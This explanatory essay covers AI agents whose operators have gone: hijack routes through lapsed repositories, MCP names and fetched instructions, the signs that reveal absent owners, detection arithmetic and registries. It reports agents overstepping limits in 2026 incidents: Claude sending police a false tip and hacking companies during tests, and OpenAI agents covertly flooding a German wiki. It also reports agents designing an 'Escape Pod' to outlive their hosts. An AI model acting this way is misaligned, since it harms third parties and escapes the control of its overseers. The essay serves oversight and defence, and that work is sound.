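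Digital signatures, which let a program check who made a file no matter where it came from, are the best protection for unattended software. An antivirus company had abandoned a storage bucket from which its customers' Linux servers still requested updates. watchTowr couldn't have used the bucket to send those servers a false update, because they accept only files signed with the right key. A signature check works even if nobody notices that the bucket has a new owner, so it would still protect an agent whose operator had died.

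### Agents that read from a lapsed address

Agents, like other software, depend on names that others control. Their skills are often stored in GitHub repositories, and marketplaces list thousands of skills without storing the files themselves. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 different skills and found seven abandoned repositories whose names somebody else could claim. These repositories affected 121 skills, about one in 2,000 of those collected, and one of them had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

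The outside tools that agents use have the same weakness. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced, and each tool comes from a program called an MCP server. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined 67,057 listings in six directories. For 304 of them, or about one in 220, the developer had changed accounts and a stranger could have registered the old account name. Users who later updated the tool would then have received the stranger's version under a name they already trusted.

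How much power the new holder would gain depends on what the agent takes from the address.

| What the agent takes | What the new holder could do | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as a price list | Mislead the agent, or hide instructions in the page | The model ignoring instructions it finds in a page |
| Instructions, such as a skill file | Tell the agent what to do with its existing accounts | The model refusing, or the agent using a saved copy |
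| Software, such as a tool or update | Run any program that the agent's permissions allow | A signature check, or a fixed version |

The first row covers the most agents. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw, fetch content from third parties. Most of the addresses they fetch from presumably still belong to their original owners. A model may also recognise a suspicious instruction, unlike an ordinary program, which runs whatever code it receives.

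An agent that saved a copy of a skill before its owner died, and never updates that copy, is safe if someone else later takes over the skill's source. Automatic updates, which normally make software safer, would expose the agent, and so would a file it downloads again on every visit, such as Moltbook's instructions.

By default, the desktop programs that Li and Gao tested ask the user to approve each use of a tool. An abandoned agent with that setting would wait forever for an answer. An agent that keeps running must therefore have approval turned off, so nobody would see a strange request before the agent carried it out.

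There is no published case of a stranger taking over an abandoned AI agent by claiming a lapsed name. Holzbauer and colleagues, like Li and Gao, showed that a takeover was possible but didn't observe one. The nearest case, cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), involves skills with instructions for agents to run nonexistent software packages. A language model had apparently invented the package names, and outsiders later registered them. But nobody had owned those names before, and the agents that used them may have had attentive operators.

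The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that no such takeover has happened, because an abandoned agent has no owner to report it. Attackers also have easier options, since about a quarter of the dormant company agents Pogorelec described already accepted start requests from outside.

If it did happen, the new holder could direct the agent without paying for it, and nobody would know to hold them responsible. The agent would still stop when the dead owner's card failed, unless the new holder found it useful enough to take over the bills. A well-meaning holder could try telling the agent to shut down, but might hesitate to do even that. When compromised websites contacted watchTowr's domains, the researchers returned an error message and deliberately sent no commands, to stay within the law.

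## Signs that an agent has no active operator, and who would see them

The companies and people that come into contact with an abandoned agent each see only some of the signs that its operator has gone. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for harmful agents and calls it an observability gap. The model provider sees the agent's calls and which account made them, but not what the agent does elsewhere. The people affected see what the agent does, but they don't know whose account it uses or which company supplies its model.

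They give the example of an attack by an AI agent that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained in 2026. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own tests. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the attack traffic, and neither company understood the whole incident until their investigations connected. Both companies had staff working on the problem, which would be unlikely if the radio collector's agent caused one.

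### The bank, the host and the model provider

The collector's bank can see that he no longer uses his card for groceries but still pays two technology companies with it. Something may have happened to him, or he may have switched to another card. The bank can't see that the payments support an agent, and it has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

The host can see when someone last logged in to the account's control panel and whether its emails to the operator arrive. A bounced email is a stronger sign than an unanswered one, because many attentive customers ignore routine notices. If the operator's email address uses a lapsed domain, every notice will bounce until somebody else registers the domain. Anyone can look up the domain's registration. But the host can't tell whether the operator still sends the agent instructions through a chat app, and a working server may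 need no login for a year. Hosts mostly act on unpaid bills and complaints, and their inactivity rules don't apply while the agent keeps the server busy.

The model provider is best placed to notice. While the collector was alive, his new instructions appeared in the text that the agent's software sent to the model. After his death, the only new text would be heartbeat prompts, auction listings and emails from strangers. Repeated failed calls are another sign. If the provider retired his model, the agent would make 48 failed calls a day, or more than 1,400 in a month, and an attentive operator would probably have changed the setting long before then. But the agent could no longer write to sellers once its calls began to fail, so this sign would come too late to help them.

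A provider would have to store and search its customers' prompts to find absent owners this way, and many customers would object. The provider also earns money from every successful call, so it has little reason to look unless it suspects misuse. If the owner runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no model provider sees the prompts at all.

### Platforms and the people an agent writes to

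An auction site or social network can see what an agent posts, who complains about it and whether anyone has changed the account's settings, but it can't detect an owner who monitors the agent without changing anything. A platform's main reason to act is that an agent is bothering its other users.

Unspent earnings are a useful sign if the agent sells something. Suppose an agent sells books through a shop that holds the money until the seller withdraws it. A balance untouched for three years suggests that the owner has gone, but after three months the owner might only be saving up. American states generally require companies to try to contact customers who have left money unclaimed for several years, and then to hand the money over to the state. This is one of the few cases in which a company has a legal duty to look for a missing customer. If the agent keeps its earnings in a crypto wallet,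 anyone can see the untouched balance, but no company has to look for the owner.

The seller in Ohio might notice that the collector replies at four in the morning, never agrees to a phone call and asks about a valve she has already sold. She could see the same behavior if the collector were alive and left his correspondence to an agent. If the messages annoy her, the easiest response is to block the address, and then she will see no further signs.

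She wouldn't know where to send a complaint. Chocron and colleagues say that investigators can trace a single case through platform records, payments and legal requests, but that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. Polite emails about radio parts are unlikely to prompt one.

### A query for owners who have left

An employer has better records than any of these parties, because it knows when people leave. It also has more reason to act, since the agent may be using the company's data.

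Microsoft (2026) lists a ready-made search called "Orphaned Agents with Disabled Owners" for companies that use its Copilot Studio and Defender products. It works in three steps:

1. List every account in the company's directory that is still enabled.
2. Take the latest record of each agent and drop the agents that someone has deleted.
3. Return the remaining agents whose owner is not on the list of enabled accounts.

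Once the IT department had disabled the sales analyst's account, the search would return the agent that kept updating customer records the next time someone ran it, provided the agent was in Microsoft's records. Microsoft's separate search for dormant agents, which looks for published agents that nobody has used for 30 days, would miss it because it runs every night. Microsoft suggests quarantining agents without an owner while a company decides whether to delete them or give them a new one.

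Somebody still has to run or schedule the search, which covers only agents recorded in Microsoft's software. Microsoft has since replaced the table of agents that the original search used with one that covers agents registered in Agent 365, its service for managing agents. An updated version of the search, *Orphaned Agents with Disabled Owners* for *A365 AI Agents*, also leaves out any agent that an administrator has already blocked.

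Small differences in a search for agents whose owners have gone change what it finds. KQL Search's *Orphaned Security Agent Detection* looks for owners who are missing from the directory, so it would miss an agent whose owner's account is disabled but still listed. It also skips agents on local machines and agents with no recorded owner, and it flags an agent with two owners even if only one has gone.

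A search for agents whose listed owner no longer has an enabled account can return some that aren't abandoned, because a colleague may have taken over an agent without changing the owner field. The search also misses agents forgotten by employees who moved to another department, because their accounts are still enabled.

### Why most flagged agents may have an operator

Abandoned agents may be rare among all agents, and then even a good test will mostly flag agents that someone is looking after. Suppose that 2% of agents are abandoned, and that a test catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the others. These figures are invented. Among 1,000 agents, 20 are abandoned and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 that have operators. The chance that a flagged agent is abandoned is therefore

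18/(18 + 49) = 27%

A company that switched off all 67 flagged agents would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

The same test's flags are much more often correct where abandonment is more common. If 20% of agents were abandoned, perhaps because a company had just laid off many of the people who built them, 82% of the flagged agents would be abandoned. It therefore makes sense to start by testing agents whose creators have left.

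A second sign is that the operator doesn't answer messages. Suppose somebody writes to the operators of all 67 flagged agents and waits a month. Nobody answers for the 18 abandoned ones. How useful this sign is depends on how many of the other 49 operators also fail to answer.

| Share of attentive operators who don't answer | Flagged agents with no answer | Share of those that are abandoned |
|---|---|---|
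| 81% | 58 | 31% |
| 30% | 33 | 55% |
| 2% | 19 | 95% |

The first row uses a survey of Moltbook owners, in which 232 of 285 people gave no valid answer. The last row uses Microsoft's scream test, in which about 2% of servers had no response after 30 days. Both are rough guides to how attentive operators behave, because some of the people who didn't respond may really have gone. The rates still differ greatly, as Moltbook owners lost nothing by ignoring the survey, whereas people who ignored Microsoft stood to lose a machine. A warning that the agent will stop in 30 days unless someone objects is therefore a much better test of whether it has an operator than a friendly enquiry.

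The calculation assumes that operators who trigger a false alarm are as likely to answer as any others, but in practice they would often be less likely to. An operator who spends two months in hospital may trigger the alarm by not logging in and then miss the message for the same reason. If 60% of the 49 failed to answer instead of 30%, only 38% of the silent cases would be abandoned.

An agent that handles its owner's email could answer a message sent to check whether he is still active, so the message should ask for something the agent can't do, such as signing in with a physical security key.

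### OpenLife's proof of life

OpenLife's agents developed their own test for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether another account belonged to an autonomous agent or to a person who was prompting a model by hand and passing off the results as an agent's work. Masumori and colleagues report that sami proposed a "proof of life" with three parts, and that the other agents adopted it:

- a credential that the agent obtains by getting through an authentication gateway without help
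- a continuous record of running on its own budget
- signatures from established agents that recognise it as the same continuing agent

For the third part, the agents sign a hash of one another's memory, a short code calculated from its contents.

The test shows that an agent has continued, but not that anyone is overseeing it. An abandoned agent could get the credential on its own, keep its spending record going until its money ran out, and collect signatures from other agents that had no information about its owner. OpenLife's agents had operators who could halt them, but the proof doesn't record this.

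The agents also devised what they called an Escape Pod, which would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once a group agreed that the agent's host had died. If this worked for abandoned agents, it could keep one running after its host closed the account, again without checking whether the agent had an operator.

Proof of oversight would need a recent action that only the operator could take, such as signing a dated message with a key the agent can't reach. The signature would show that the operator was alive and still had the key, though he might not have read anything the agent had written.

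### How long it took to notice agents that had operators

Several incidents in 2026 went unnoticed or unreported for months, even though the agents belonged to large AI companies with detailed records. These agents had operators, so the incidents show only that operators can fail to pick up on problems with agents they are still running.

On 18 July, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police hadn't known about the tip until then, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay in detecting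 and reporting it "unacceptable" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic may have found the tip before 7 October, since the 81 days include the time it took to report it.

The spam label kept the tip from investigators, but it also meant that nobody was likely to ask who had sent it. Filters could hide an abandoned agent's messages in the same way. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it notified every government agency involved in this and similar cases, and that the real-world impact was minimal. If an abandoned agent had sent the tip, it would have had no operator to tell the police.

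Organisations have also missed far more serious intrusions. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Claude hacked three companies during testing and that two of them hadn't noticed. Anthropic had found those cases by scanning about 141,000 records of its tests, but the scan missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic took about seven months, until August, to find that one, even though it held the records and had every reason to search them. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

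In another case, agents exchanged messages on DseWiki, a German programming site. The site had received only about 10 edits in the previous 20 years, according to Lacsina in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 May | The agents make their first successful edit |
| By 19 June | The site's administrator is deleting their pages |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the activity |
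| 4 September | Reuters reports it |
| By 7 September | OpenAI confirms the incident |

The date of the first edit comes from tbreak (2026). Seetharaman and Satter give the June and August dates in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, and report that OpenAI officials learned of the activity weeks before the story appeared but kept it quiet.

The administrator of the German wiki noticed the agents' pages within four weeks but took them for spam. At the peak he was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, and he couldn't stop the agents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and that the researchers inferred OpenAI staff had shut the agents down. If the agents had been abandoned, the administrator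 would have had to keep deleting pages until the money to run them ran out or another company stepped in.

Volunteers then looked for similar activity elsewhere. By 10 September they had traced likely agent posts to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. They could read the posts, but on most of the sites they couldn't tell who was running the agents.

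### What a register of agents would reveal

Even if each agent had carried an identifier, the volunteers might still not have known whom to contact. *Law at the Speed of AI* distinguishes an identifier, which shows only that an AI agent was involved, from a registration that also names the legal person responsible for it. It describes a scheme by Werbach in which basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier and standard registration also records the responsible deployer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends persistent identifiers that distinguish even otherwise identical agents and link them to their principals. *TessIndex* (2026) describes a registry that links each agent to an accountable owner.

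With a name and address, the seller in Ohio could write to the collector directly, and getting no reply would be a sign that the collector was gone. But the register would still list him as the owner years after his death. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a system that verifies at registration that the owner is a real person, without revealing who it is. The seller would then know that someone had once been responsible for the agent, but not whom to ask.

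A public register could be checked much as Microsoft's query checks staff accounts, by comparing the owners it lists with death records and lists of dissolved companies. This would find the collector, but not a living owner who had lost interest. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes expiring credentials, which could reveal both cases as long as the agent couldn't renew them itself.

*AI Identity* (2026) notes that the United States has no federal law on AI identity and that no technical standard covers the whole life of an agent's delegated authority. If registration stayed voluntary, the register would probably miss many abandoned agents.
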